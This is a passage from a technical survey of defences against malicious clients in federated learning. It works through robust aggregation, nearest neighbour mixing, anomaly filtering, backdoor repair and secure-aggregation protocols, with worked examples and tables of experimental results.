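| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

When every client was honest, bucketing removed most of the harm that the two medians did. Copying an honest client is a mild attack against bucketing, because a copied update cannot move a bucket's average far. Wang and colleagues used a stronger attack on MNIST, in which malicious clients reversed the honest average, enlarged it and sent the result. With 20 clients and half of the data sorted by class, the aggregation rules they tested could handle at least six malicious clients without bucketing but failed at five with it, as expected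 from the arithmetic.

### Nearest neighbour mixing

Random groups put malicious updates together with honest ones. Nearest neighbour mixing (NNM), the method that *Fixing by Mixing* proposes, chooses each group by similarity instead. The server replaces every update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, counting the update itself:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j \in N_i} x_j$$

where $N_i$ is the set of those n − f neighbours. The server still has n vectors afterwards, and it passes them to the aggregation rule.

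Suppose honest clients send 1, 2, 3 and 4, a malicious one sends 10, and f = 1. Each update has four neighbours.

| Update | Nearest four | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 |
| 10 (malicious) | 2, 3, 4, 10 | 4.75 |

The median of the mixed values is 2.5, exactly the honest mean, while the median of the original values is 3.

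A less extreme attack does more harm because the malicious value is close enough to be included in honest clients' averages. If the malicious client sends 4.5, the four values nearest to 3 are 2, 3, 4 and 4.5. The updates 3, 4 and 4.5 all become 3.375, and so does the median. Without mixing, the median would have been 3, which is closer to the honest mean.

*Fixing by Mixing* proves that NNM followed by an (f, κ)-robust rule has a coefficient of at most

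$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1)$$

The improvement is large when malicious clients are rare. With one malicious client among 1,000, the known bound on κ for Krum is about 6.0, because Krum returns a single client's update however few attackers there are. NNM lowers the bound to 0.056. No rule can entirely remove the error caused by differences between honest clients, but a smaller κ brings the guarantee closer to that minimum.

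As the malicious share grows, the advantage disappears. NNM improves the bound only if κ′ is below κ, and rearranging the formula gives

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{\kappa}{8+9\kappa}$$

Wang and colleagues cite this condition as a limit on NNM. The right-hand side approaches 1/9 as κ grows but never reaches it, so the theory shows no improvement once a ninth of clients are malicious. However, the theory compares only upper bounds, and a rule can perform much better than its bound.

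The main MNIST test in *Fixing by Mixing* was well beyond that limit, with 4 malicious clients among 17 and very uneven data (α = 0.1). Clients sent momentum, a running average of their recent gradients, which smooths out random variation. The table shows the lowest accuracy, in per cent, across five attacks. Training without attackers reached 98.0%.

| Aggregation rule | Alone | With bucketing | With NNM |
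|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.19 | 36.10 | 70.07 |
| Geometric median | 57.86 | 39.83 | 75.27 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.48 | 42.80 | 75.20 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.45 | 42.80 | 79.04 |

For Krum in this test, the formula gives a bound of 8.7 without NNM and 23.8 with it. The guarantee became almost three times weaker, while worst-case accuracy rose from chance to 70%. The trimmed mean's guarantee was already close to the best possible order without NNM, yet adding NNM raised its accuracy by more than 50 points. *Fixing by Mixing* suggests that analysing average cases rather than worst cases might explain this gap between theory and practice.

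Under small coordinated shifts, adding NNM lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 92.0% to 81.3%. The server's operator does not know which attack to expect, so it is fairer to compare defences by their worst case. All the figures are the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, which may overstate the performance of methods whose accuracy later falls.

The two figures for bucketing are equal because seventeen clients form nine buckets, and a trimmed mean that drops four values from each end keeps only the median. Up to four of the nine buckets could be malicious, which left bucketing very little margin.

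In a test with 20 clients and half the data sorted by class, Wang and colleagues also found that rules combined with NNM kept high accuracy even with nine malicious clients. With six malicious clients, these combinations failed once more than about 80% of the data was sorted by class. Honest updates were then so far apart that their nearest neighbours often included malicious ones, as in the example with 4.5.

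*ProDiGy* (2025) states that NNM takes more computation than bucketing but improves robustness more. For NNM, the server has to compare every pair of client updates, as it does for Krum. It also has to see the individual updates, so NNM needs a special protocol to work with secure aggregation.

### Robust mixing

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, generalise NNM. They call a transformation an (f, δ) robust mixing if, placed before any (f, κ)-robust rule, it gives a combined coefficient of

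$$\kappa' = \delta\,(1+\kappa)$$

For NNM, δ is 8f/(n − f). Gaucher and colleagues derive other mixing methods from gossip algorithms, in which clients without a server repeatedly average their values with their neighbours' values. The server simulates one such step. For each client, it takes the differences between that client's update and all the others, combines them with a robust summing rule, and subtracts the result from that client's update.

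NNM is the version that sums only the n − f smallest differences and divides by n − f. In the first NNM example, the four smallest differences from 4 are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Their sum divided by four is 1.5, and subtracting this from 4 gives 2.5, as before. Another summing rule, CS₊, halves δ to 4f/(n − f). By the same algebra, the guarantee improves whenever f/n is below κ/(4 + 5κ), which raises the upper limit on f/n from 1/9 to 1/5.

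Gaucher and colleagues also offer an answer to the question that Karimireddy and colleagues left open about centred clipping. Their version is a form of the Huber estimator from classical statistics. At every step, it resets the clipping radius to the distance between the current guess and the 2f-th furthest update from it. If fewer than a third of clients are malicious, its coefficient comes arbitrarily close to 2f/(n − 3f) after enough steps.

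The next table shows the values of these formulas for 100 clients. Lower values are better, and no rule can achieve a value below 0.06 with 5 malicious clients or 0.33 with 20.

| Aggregation rule | 5 malicious: alone | NNM | CS₊ | 20 malicious: alone | NNM | CS₊ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 6.33 | 3.09 | 1.54 | 8.00 | 18.00 | 9.00 |
| Either median | 4.46 | 2.30 | 1.15 | 7.11 | 16.22 | 8.11 |
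| Trimmed mean | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 2.67 | 7.33 | 3.67 |
| Huber estimator | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The Huber estimator alone has a stronger theoretical guarantee than every combination with mixing, and adding mixing would only weaken it. Experiments do not show that it is also more accurate. Wang and colleagues tested an older Huber rule, without this automatic radius, on 20 clients, five of them malicious. Its accuracy fell to 9.8% under the worst of six attacks, while the coordinate-wise median kept 88.1%. The bounds are useful for ruling out hidden failures, but they are a poor guide to which combination will be most accurate.

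### When the server guesses f wrongly

ARC, NNM and the new Huber estimator all use f, which a server rarely knows. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, work out the effect of using an estimate $\hat f$ instead. If the estimate is at least as high as the true number, the rule remains robust, but its coefficient cannot be below

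$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}$$

For 100 clients with 5 malicious, this minimum is 0.06 if the server correctly guesses the number of malicious clients, 0.27 if it guesses 20 and 0.73 if it guesses 40. Even when no clients are malicious, the minimum is 0.25 for a guess of 20, because a rule built to withstand 20 attackers has to discount some information from honest clients. Krum combined with NNM stays within a factor of 84 of the minimum as long as the guess is not too low.

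Chen and colleagues show that the error can be arbitrarily large if the estimate of f is too low. NNM can cause the same problem for a rule that does not use f, such as the median. Suppose three honest clients send 1, 2 and 3, and two malicious ones send 1,000. The plain median is 3. If the server first applies NNM with an estimate of 1, it averages each update with its three nearest neighbours. Each honest update is then averaged with one malicious value, so all three become 251.5, and the median of the mixed updates is also 251.5.

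## Combining anomaly detection with robust aggregation

A server can also remove suspicious clients before it aggregates and repair the model afterwards. Detection removes updates that stand out, robust aggregation limits the damage from those that detection misses, and repair, usually further training on clean data, targets any small effect that remains in the model.

### What robust aggregation guarantees alone

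Robust rules allow for clients that send anything at all, which may seem excessive if real attackers only poison their data. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, proved that it is not. They assume a smooth loss whose gradient vanishes only at a minimum, which is not true of neural networks in general. Suppose f of n clients train faithfully on fully poisoned data. No method that relies only on the clients' gradients can then guarantee a final loss closer to the best possible than about

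$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

Here ζ² is the average squared distance between honest clients' gradients and their mean, and μ describes how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. The trimmed mean with momentum achieves an error of the same order even when the f clients send arbitrary vectors.

The limit exists because poisoned data can look exactly like unusual honest data. Suppose a server estimates an average from ten clients, up to two of which are malicious. Eight clients send 0 and two send 10. If the two that sent 10 are malicious, the right answer is 0. If two of those that sent 0 are malicious, the honest average is 2.5. The server receives the same ten values in both cases, so the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 1.25, which is wrong by 1.25 either way. The same worst-case limit applies to a filter that uses only the updates.

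Attackers also slow training. One term in the number of rounds needed grows with (1 + f)/n, where f is the number of attackers tolerated and n is the number of clients. With 100 clients, tolerating 20 attackers instead of none raises this factor from 0.01 to 0.21. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved matching upper and lower limits on the number of rounds only for well-conditioned problems, where the loss curves about equally in all directions. They conjecture that their upper limit is also the best possible for other problems.

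If b of each client's m examples are also corrupted, the error grows by about (b/m) · σ²/μ, where σ² is the variance of gradients within a client's data. This extra term does not depend on how much clients differ from one another, so when they differ a lot, 20 fully poisoned clients among 100 do more harm than 100 clients with a fifth of their data poisoned.

### When filtering helps

Since the limit is proportional to f/n, removing malicious clients should help, but filters also remove honest ones. If a filter has recall r and false-positive rate p, then f(1 − r) malicious and (n − f)(1 − p) honest clients remain. The malicious share becomes

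$$\frac{f(1-r)}{f(1-r)+(n-f)(1-p)}$$

A filter that removes a fraction r of malicious updates and a fraction p of honest ones multiplies the ratio of malicious to honest updates by (1 − r)/(1 − p), so the malicious share falls only if r exceeds p. A filter that always removes half the updates must therefore remove more than half of the malicious ones to reduce their share.

The aggregation rule applied after anomaly detection also needs a value for f. The table uses Chen, Zhang and Huang's formula to show the lowest possible robustness coefficient κ, first with f set to the number of malicious clients that remain and then with f left at 20. Lower values of κ are better.

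| | No filter | r = 0.6, p = 0.1 | r = 0.2, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients left | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Honest clients left | 80 | 72 | 48 |
| Malicious share | 20% | 10% | 25% |
| Lowest κ, true number known | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Lowest κ, still assuming 20 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.71 |

The filter with r = 0.6 halves the malicious share, but the best possible guarantee gets slightly worse if the server leaves f at 20. A trimmed mean would then discard 40 of the 80 remaining values for each weight. The server cannot subtract all 20 removed clients from f, because only 12 of them were malicious. Setting f to 0 while 8 attackers remain would void the guarantee. If the filter were certain to catch at least half the attackers, the server could safely lower f to 10, which would improve the best possible guarantee to 0.16.

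The filter with r = 0.2 creates a different problem, because a server that assumes 20% of the remaining 64 clients are malicious would set f to 12, when the true number is 16. In either case, κ measures error against the honest updates that remain, so it does not include the harm to honest clients that the filter excluded.

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) observed this problem in *FLAME*. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor succeeded 81.9% of the time with no defence and 100% with Krum, FoolsGold or Auror. They explain that these defences removed many honest updates but too few poisoned ones, which raised the share of poisoned updates among those that remained.

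### Bulyan: selection, then a trimmed average

Krum tends to miss large changes in a few weights. To address this, *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) introduced Bulyan, an early two-step method that adds a check on each weight. The server first runs Krum repeatedly, setting aside the chosen update each time, until it has selected n − 2f updates. For each weight, it then averages the n − 4f selected values closest to their median.

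With 11 clients, two of them malicious, Bulyan selects seven updates and then, for each weight, averages the three values closest to the median. Suppose both malicious updates are selected, and the seven values for one weight are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 9 and 9. The median is 1.1, and the three values closest to it average 1.1, which is near the honest clients' average of 1.0. Krum alone would have returned 9 if it had picked a malicious update.

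This protection requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so 100 clients can include at most 24 malicious ones, compared with 48 for Krum. It also discards many values from honest clients. If the server assumes 20 attackers among 100 clients, it averages only 20 values per weight, even when nobody is malicious.

*A Little Is Enough* (2019) found that small coordinated shifts could evade both of Bulyan's steps. Adding a second step helps little if it filters out the same kind of large deviation as the first.

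### FLAME: clustering, clipping and noise

FLAME's design assumes that some malicious updates will pass its filter. The server first clusters the client models with HDBSCAN, using the cosine distance between each pair. A cluster must contain more than half of the clients, so there can be only one, and the server rejects every model outside that cluster.

FLAME's rule handles attackers who behave in different ways. Suppose some malicious clients send random models and others send backdoored ones. An algorithm that must form two clusters, such as Auror's k-means, may put the random models in one cluster and all other models in the second, so the backdoored models pass. FLAME can reject both kinds without grouping them together.

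Next, the server measures the length $e_i$ of every client's update and takes the median, $S_t$. It includes the rejected clients so that the median stays within the range of honest lengths even if the filter has removed honest models. It then shortens any accepted update longer than $S_t$ to that length. If five updates have lengths 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 20, and all five pass the filter, the server shortens the last two to 1.4. This reduces the fifth update's largest possible effect on the average from 4 to 0.28.

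Finally, the server averages the accepted updates and adds random noise to every weight, with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \lambda S_t, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

The parameters ε and δ come from differential privacy, which limits how much any one piece of data can affect a result. Smaller values give stronger protection but require more noise. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a model with enough of this protection cannot retain a backdoor, but their formal proof covers only linear models.

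The experiments cannot have used as much noise as a strong privacy guarantee requires. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, λ is about 4.8. For the paper's network of 507,000 weights, the noise vector would be about 3,400 times as long as the median update and would destroy the model. FLAME's noise should therefore be judged by its measured effect.

Nguyen and colleagues measured that effect on network traffic from household devices, with 40 of 100 clients malicious. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then attack success rate, both in per cent.

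| Noise level σ | Noise alone | Clustering and noise | Clustering, clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 / 100 | 80.5 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| 0.08 | 66.7 / 3.5 | 66.7 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| 0.10 | 54.2 / 0 | 66.1 / 0 | 87.6 / 0 |

Noise alone stopped the backdoor only at a level that ruined the model. After clustering, the lowest noise level tested was enough, but the table has no result without noise, so clustering may account for some of the protection attributed to noise. A better test of the steps after clustering used malicious clients with varying amounts of poisoned data, which made them harder to distinguish from honest clients. Clustering alone left attack success at 100%, while the full method reduced it to 0%, but this comparison does not separate the effects of clipping and noise.

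On CIFAR-10 with 20% of clients malicious, FLAME again stopped the backdoor completely, with 91.9% clean accuracy. Clipping and noise without clustering also stopped it, but clean accuracy was 78.9%. With the coordinate-wise median, clean accuracy was 50.1%. FLAME reduced clean accuracy more under two other attacks, by four to five points compared with no defence.

FLAME's filter made many errors. On CIFAR-10, 13.8% of the models it accepted were malicious, down from 20% before filtering. On Reddit comments, it accepted no malicious models but rejected about 3.5 honest ones for each malicious one. FLAME reports these results as true-positive and true-negative rates, but defines them as the shares of rejected and accepted models that the filter classified correctly. When clients' data were very uneven, the filter failed to find the poisoned models, but attack success remained at 0% and accuracy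 fell by only about one point. This test covered a single round late in training, so it gives little evidence of how such errors accumulate.

FLAME accepted every model when exactly half the clients were malicious. When more than half were malicious, they could form the accepted cluster themselves, and the defence failed.

### Adding the server's own training

A server with its own data can use that data to filter client updates and to train the model. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) combines both uses with a robust aggregation rule. In each round, the server filters the updates, takes the geometric median of those that remain, clips the result, and then trains the model on its own data.

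The better of the two filters they tried estimates how much an update $\Delta_i$ would reduce the loss on the server's data:

$$s_i = -\langle \Delta_i, \nabla f_0\rangle - \rho\,\lVert \Delta_i\rVert^2$$

Here $\nabla f_0$ is the server's gradient and ρ sets the penalty for long updates. If the gradient is (−2, 0) and ρ = 0.1, an update of (1, 0) scores 1.9, the reversed update (−1, 0) scores −2.1, and an overly long update of (30, 0) scores −30. The server discards the lower-scoring half.

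The server's data were deliberately poor. For handwritten characters (EMNIST), it had 900 images generated from a cursive computer font. For CIFAR-10, it had 900 photographs from another dataset, which lacked CIFAR-10's frog class. Training on these images alone gave at most about 22% accuracy. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, for different shares of malicious clients, with 20 clients per round and α = 0.3. Half the malicious clients flipped signs and half flipped labels.

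| Server's steps | EMNIST: 0% | 30% | 60% | CIFAR-10: 0% | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median and clipping | 85.8 | 83.0 | 4.1 | 73.8 | 66.1 | 9.0 |
| With the filter | 84.9 | 71.4 | 2.2 | 71.7 | 56.6 | 9.9 |
| With server training | 85.7 | 82.9 | 6.0 | 73.5 | 65.5 | 9.9 |
| With both | 84.7 | 84.6 | 74.7 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 52.9 |

When 30% of clients were malicious, adding only the filter reduced accuracy by about ten points. Mai and colleagues explain that the geometric median could already cope with that many attackers, and that the filter removed honest updates the median could have used. They do not report recall, so it is unclear whether the malicious share of the remaining updates rose or fell.

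The filter became useful once the server also trained the model on its own data. Perhaps this kept the model in a region where the server could still use that data to tell good updates from bad ones. With 12 malicious clients among 20, a filter that removes ten clients must catch at least eight of the malicious ones to restore an honest majority, and judging by the results, it often did.

The other filter, which rejected any update pointing away from the server's own direction, was much less reliable. At some settings, the server eventually rejected every client's update and learning stopped. On EMNIST with 30% malicious clients, this reduced accuracy to 35%. The loss-based filter avoids this because it always keeps half of the updates. The whole method is a heuristic with no proof, and it was not tested against attackers who adapted to it.

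### FedMAST: a robust rule only in suspicious rounds

Medians can harm a model when every client is honest, so it makes sense to use them only when something looks wrong. FedMAST, the history-based method from *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, does this. It scores each update by comparing it with the others in the round, comparing it with previously accepted updates, and checking pairs of features that normally change together. The server usually rejects a client if at least two of these three scores are too high. A fourth score measures slow, consistent drift in how each client's changes are distributed within the network's layers.

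The server treats a round as suspicious if, for example, a client's updates drift slowly over time, or the accepted updates are further from the historical norm than the rejected ones. In a suspicious round, it takes the coordinate-wise median of the accepted updates instead of their average, or leaves the model unchanged if it accepted fewer than three.

In the main tests, ten of 100 clients took part in each CIFAR-10 round and the data were only mildly uneven (α = 0.9). FedMAST kept the average attack success rate below 3% under six backdoor attacks, while the defences chosen for comparison left it above 85%. The table shows one attack, which aligned malicious updates with honest ones layer by layer and used three malicious clients per round. AlignIns is a detector that compares the directions and signs of updates. The malicious share is calculated from the reported recall and false-positive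 rates. It was 30% before filtering.

| Defence | Recall | False-positive rate | Malicious share after filtering | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignIns | 46% | 65% | 40% | 100% |
| FLAME | 50% | 26% | 23% | 94.7% |
| FedMAST | 92% | 24% | 4% | 1.6% |

AlignIns increased the malicious share of the remaining updates because it rejected honest updates more often than malicious ones. FLAME reduced that share, but enough malicious updates got through to preserve the backdoor.

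Most of FedMAST's success against this attack came from the slow-drift score. Without it, recall during the attack fell from 99.7% to 29.6% and attack success rose from 1.2% to 24.1%. Against another attack, the other three scores caught every malicious update and the slow-drift score caught none. The paper's ablations remove sources of evidence but do not test FedMAST without its switch to median aggregation, so the benefit of that switch is unknown.

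The main tests also began with a history of 50 attack-free rounds. When an attack began in the first round with no stored history, FedMAST accepted the malicious update in each of its two warm-up rounds, and attack success reached about 20%. It then rejected all 98 later malicious updates. This test used a different attack, which the three main scores can detect without a long history of each client.

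Many of the wrongly rejected updates came from honest clients with unusual data. Across the six attacks, five clients' datasets accounted for a third of wrongful rejections but only 6.5% of honest participation. The server rejected their updates 69% of the time.

### Hammer and Anvil: large and small deviations

Bulyan, FLAME and FedMAST all mainly look for updates that differ from honest ones. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that such defences need to be paired with one that works when the differences are small. They define a backdoor's deviation δ as the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Outlier detection and robust aggregation (the "anvil") should stop a backdoor if δ is above a threshold $\delta_1$, and fine-tuning the aggregated model on clean data (the "hammer") should remove it if δ is below another threshold $\delta_2$.

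If a detector catches deviations above 5 and fine-tuning removes those below 3, an attacker can succeed with deviations between 3 and 5. Fine-tuning that works up to 6 would close this gap. Combining two outlier defences would not close it, because both would miss small deviations.

For the repair step, Fenaux and colleagues adapted super-fine-tuning, which removes backdoors by training on clean examples with a learning rate that starts very high. This often destroyed the federated models, so they limited the length of each gradient. They fine-tuned for 100 passes over the clean data and kept the version with the highest clean accuracy, since a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success.

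They then designed attacks for an opponent who knows the defence, its settings and every honest update in the round. They report breaking 13 defences but tested only seven, including their own fine-tuning method and two versions of one aggregation rule. They argue by analogy that the other six would fail because those defences use similar principles or contain a part that has already failed.

The tests used 20 clients and CIFAR-10, and a defence counted as broken when attack success exceeded 50%. The table shows how many malicious clients were needed to break each defence before and after adding fine-tuning. In the first three rows, no attack with up to eight malicious clients succeeded after fine-tuning, so the last two columns show the results with eight. In the other rows, those columns show the results with the number of malicious clients that broke the defence despite fine-tuning. Median-of-means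 works much like bucketing followed by a median, and its robust version repeats this with several random groupings.

| Defence | Clients needed, alone | Clients needed, with fine-tuning | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-metrics detector | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
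| Median-of-means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |
| Robust median-of-means | 2 | 2 | 94.3% | 81.2% |

Fine-tuning alone failed against one malicious client, with an attack success rate of 87.5%. Combining it with FLAME, Krum or the multi-metrics detector also gave protection on MNIST and on uneven CIFAR-10 data (α = 0.5), but the protection was weak with the multi-metrics detector, where the trigger still worked more than a third of the time. The combinations also had lower clean accuracy than the undefended model, which reached 84.6% with eight malicious clients. The difference was almost ten percentage points with FLAME.

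Fenaux and colleagues support their numbered propositions with informal arguments and give no formula for either threshold, so the theory is less settled than it looks. One of their results also fits the theory poorly. If every robust rule stopped all sufficiently large deviations, median-of-means should have resisted very large malicious updates, but their attack used such updates to break it. Limiting an update's effect evidently does not necessarily remove its backdoor.

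The paper explicitly conjectures that some pair of defences closes the gap completely. The three successful combinations support this, but they show only that the tested attacks failed. The paper argues that the best possible attack on an outlier defence is also the best attack on its combination with fine-tuning. However, it does not prove that its own attacks are the best possible, and the attack on FLAME needed changes to work well on MNIST.

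Fine-tuning also requires clean data that represents all the clients. The tests used 2,000 images (4% of the training data), slightly fewer than the average client held, and using more brought little further benefit. FLTrust needs only about 100 examples. The server-learning method worked with 900 from a different source, but the fine-tuning experiments always drew the clean images from the same distribution as the clients' data. A group of hospitals could perhaps use one trusted member's records, but these might leave out some kinds of patient, which is also a risk with FLTrust's reference dataset.

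## Detecting anomalies when the server cannot see individual updates

Most of the detectors described so far need access to each client's update, and an update can reveal the data used to compute it. In a one-layer model, for example, the gradient from a single picture is that picture multiplied by the prediction error. Secure aggregation protects clients by showing the server only the sum of their updates, so the server cannot score, cluster or compare clients.

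### How masks hide an update

Suppose three clients, A, B and C, want to add up their updates to a single weight, and their updates are 4, 7 and 1. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. A and B choose 35, A and C choose 62, and B and C choose 18. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so −10 becomes 90.

| Client | Update | Masks | Sent to the server |
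|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +35 +62 | 1 |
| B | 7 | −35 +18 | 90 |
| C | 1 | −62 −18 | 21 |

The numbers sent add up to 112, which is 12 modulo 100, the true total. Whatever a client's update was, the number it sends could be anything from 0 to 99, so the server learns nothing from that number alone. Real clients mask every weight this way, and if one drops out, the others help the server reconstruct the missing masks.

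If C is malicious and uses 51 as its update, it sends 71 and the total becomes 62. The server cannot tell which client caused the increase.

### RoFL: proving that an update is small

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a hidden value meets a condition without revealing anything else about it. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) uses such proofs to enforce limits on the norms of client updates, which a malicious client would otherwise ignore.

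For each weight, the client sends a commitment $g^{w}h^{r}$, where w is the change in the weight, r is the mask, and g and h are public. The commitment hides w but prevents the client from changing it later. Multiplying two commitments adds the values inside them:

$$g^{w_1}h^{r_1}\cdot g^{w_2}h^{r_2} = g^{w_1+w_2}\,h^{r_1+r_2}$$

The server multiplies all the commitments, removes the combined mask and recovers the sum of the updates. A second value from each client, $g^{r}$, lets the server check that nobody used a false mask.

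Each client also proves either that every weight change is below a limit or that the whole update is short enough. A proof about length must also cover the individual weight changes, because the arithmetic wraps around. If numbers went back to 0 on reaching 97, the square of a change of 14 would count as 2 instead of 196.

The server learns the sum of the updates and confirms that each one is within the length limit. If it sets the limit at 1.5 times the median length, it also learns the lengths that clients report. Updates stay private even if the server colludes with a limited share of the clients, but the limit protects the model only if the server checks the proofs honestly.

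The table shows training times for a 273,000-weight network on CIFAR-10 with 48 clients. Lycklama and colleagues extrapolated the two longest times.

| What clients prove | Time per round | Data sent, relative to secure aggregation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (secure aggregation only) | 21 s | 1× | 86% |
| Length of the update | 2,250 s | 36× | 85% |
| Length, with compressed updates | 208 s | 5× | 82% |
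| Size of every weight change | 2,216 s | 24× | 85% |
| Size of a random sample of changes | 131 s | 24× | 85% |

In the last version, the server picks which changes to check after clients have committed to their updates. If at least 0.5% of the changes in an update exceed the limit, a sample of about 3,700 would miss them all only once in 100 million times. If only ten changes were too large, a sample of that size would miss them all about 87% of the time.

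### EIFFeL: a wider choice of tests

In *EIFFeL*, Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out that a single invalid update forces a RoFL server to abandon the round, because the masks cancel only if every contribution stays in the sum. A malicious client could therefore stall training. EIFFeL removes the invalid updates and adds up the rest.

It does this with secret sharing. To hide the number 5, a client picks a random line that starts at 5, such as 5 + 3x, and gives three other clients one point each (8, 11 and 14). No recipient can work out the 5 alone, because a line through a single point could start anywhere, but any two can find it by combining their points. Another client hides 2 with the line 2 + 4x and hands out 6, 10 and 14. Each recipient adds its two points, giving 14, 21 and 28. These sums lie on the line 7 + 7x, so they reveal the total, 7, but neither of the original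 numbers.

Each EIFFeL client shares its update this way, with a proof that the update passes the server's test. The other clients jointly check the proof using their shares, then add up only the shares of valid updates. EIFFeL uses curves instead of lines so malicious clients cannot recover an update by pooling their shares. With 100 clients, it tolerates up to 32 malicious ones. Even if they all collude with the server, they learn only the sum of the honest updates and that each of those updates is valid. As in RoFL, protecting the model depends on an honest server.

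The test can apply any combination of additions, multiplications and public thresholds to a single update. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tried limits on an update's length, its distance from an update the server computes from clean data, and its cosine similarity to the previous round's aggregate. They also tried Zeno++, which compares an update with a gradient from clean data, much as FLTrust does.

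With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and updates compressed to 1,000 numbers, a round took 2.4 seconds and 13 MB per client. With 10,000 numbers, it took 20.5 seconds and 132 MB. Compressing a network of 273,000 weights to 10,000 numbers reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 7%. Since both time and data grow in proportion to the size of the update, the same network without compression would need roughly nine minutes and 3.6 GB per client per round.

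### Comparing clients without seeing their updates

EIFFeL tests each update separately, so it cannot run Krum or a clustering defence. An earlier system, BREA, runs MultiKrum on hidden updates by having clients compute the distance between every pair of them. In Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' comparison, with 250 clients and updates of 1,000 numbers, BREA took just over three minutes per round, 18.5 times as long as EIFFeL.

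*Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) adds nearest neighbour mixing (NNM), which averages each update with those most similar to it. Clients secret-share their gradients with one another and use the shares to compute the distances between gradients. The server reconstructs the distances, but not the gradients, and uses them to find each client's nearest neighbours.

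The server then requests the sum of each group of neighbours by private information retrieval, which fetches data without revealing which items are wanted. The clients first add a common random vector that the server does not know, so the server receives only a masked sum. It splits this sum into new shares and returns them to the clients, which remove the mask and compute distances between the mixed updates. The server uses these distances to select updates with Krum or MultiKrum and recovers only the final result.

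The server learns the distance between every pair of clients' gradients, before and after mixing. It could use these distances to work out which hospitals have similar patients. The distances between the original gradients would also be enough to calculate DnC's scores on complete updates, so other detectors could use the same leaked information.

No client may collude with the server, because a single client could reveal the random vector and let the server unmask the sums. If f of the n clients are malicious and up to z clients pool what they see, the protocol requires n > 3f and n > 2(z + f). With 40 clients, ten of them malicious, z can be at most nine.

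Egger and Bitar tested this arrangement on MNIST with a simple linear classifier and very uneven data (α = 0.1). The table shows the highest accuracy (%) reached during training, averaged over five runs. The MultiKrum column without NNM also represents BREA.

| Attack | Krum | Krum with NNM | MultiKrum | MultiKrum with NNM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small coordinated shifts | 74.0 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 86.9 |
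| Updates opposing the honest average | 23.5 | 52.2 | 45.5 | 60.0 |
| Sign flipping | 45.5 | 61.5 | 52.8 | 61.1 |
| Label flipping | 62.1 | 89.7 | 87.1 | 89.3 |

NNM helped Krum under every attack. With MultiKrum, the gains against small shifts and label flipping were no larger than the variation between runs.

The paper gives no running times. The data each client exchanges grows with dn², where d is the number of weights and n the number of clients, compared with dn for BREA. With 40 clients, each would exchange roughly 40 times as much data as in BREA. To reduce this, Egger and Bitar have all clients measure how the loss changes along the same few random directions and share only those measurements. When they fine-tuned a language model with 355 million weights, this reduced each client's gradient to five numbers per round, but training ran for 20,000 rounds.

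### Testing the combined model

Secure aggregation still gives the server the combined model, which it can test or repair. In BaFFLe, for example, clients vote on whether to accept it. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues list other defences that work with secure aggregation. The server can apply only the largest changes in the aggregate, or clip the aggregate and add noise. It can also train several models on random groups of clients and combine their predictions by voting.

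These methods need no cryptography beyond secure aggregation, so the only extra work is the test or repair itself. BaFFLe also reveals the clients' votes, and training separate models lets the server see sums over smaller groups, which reveal more about each member. None of these methods proves anything about an individual update, so a server that finds a backdoor cannot tell which client planted it.

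### Letting clients check the server

Clients may also distrust the server, which could secretly leave out a rival hospital's updates. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the server must prove that it filtered and combined the updates correctly. The system hides each client's updates from other clients and outside auditors, but not from the server.

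Each client scales its update to length 1 and publishes commitments to the result and to the original length. The server adds up the scaled updates to get $\bar w$, and keeps client i if the cosine similarity between $w_i$ and $\bar w$ is at least τ. Divisions and square roots are expensive to prove, so the server proves an equivalent condition:

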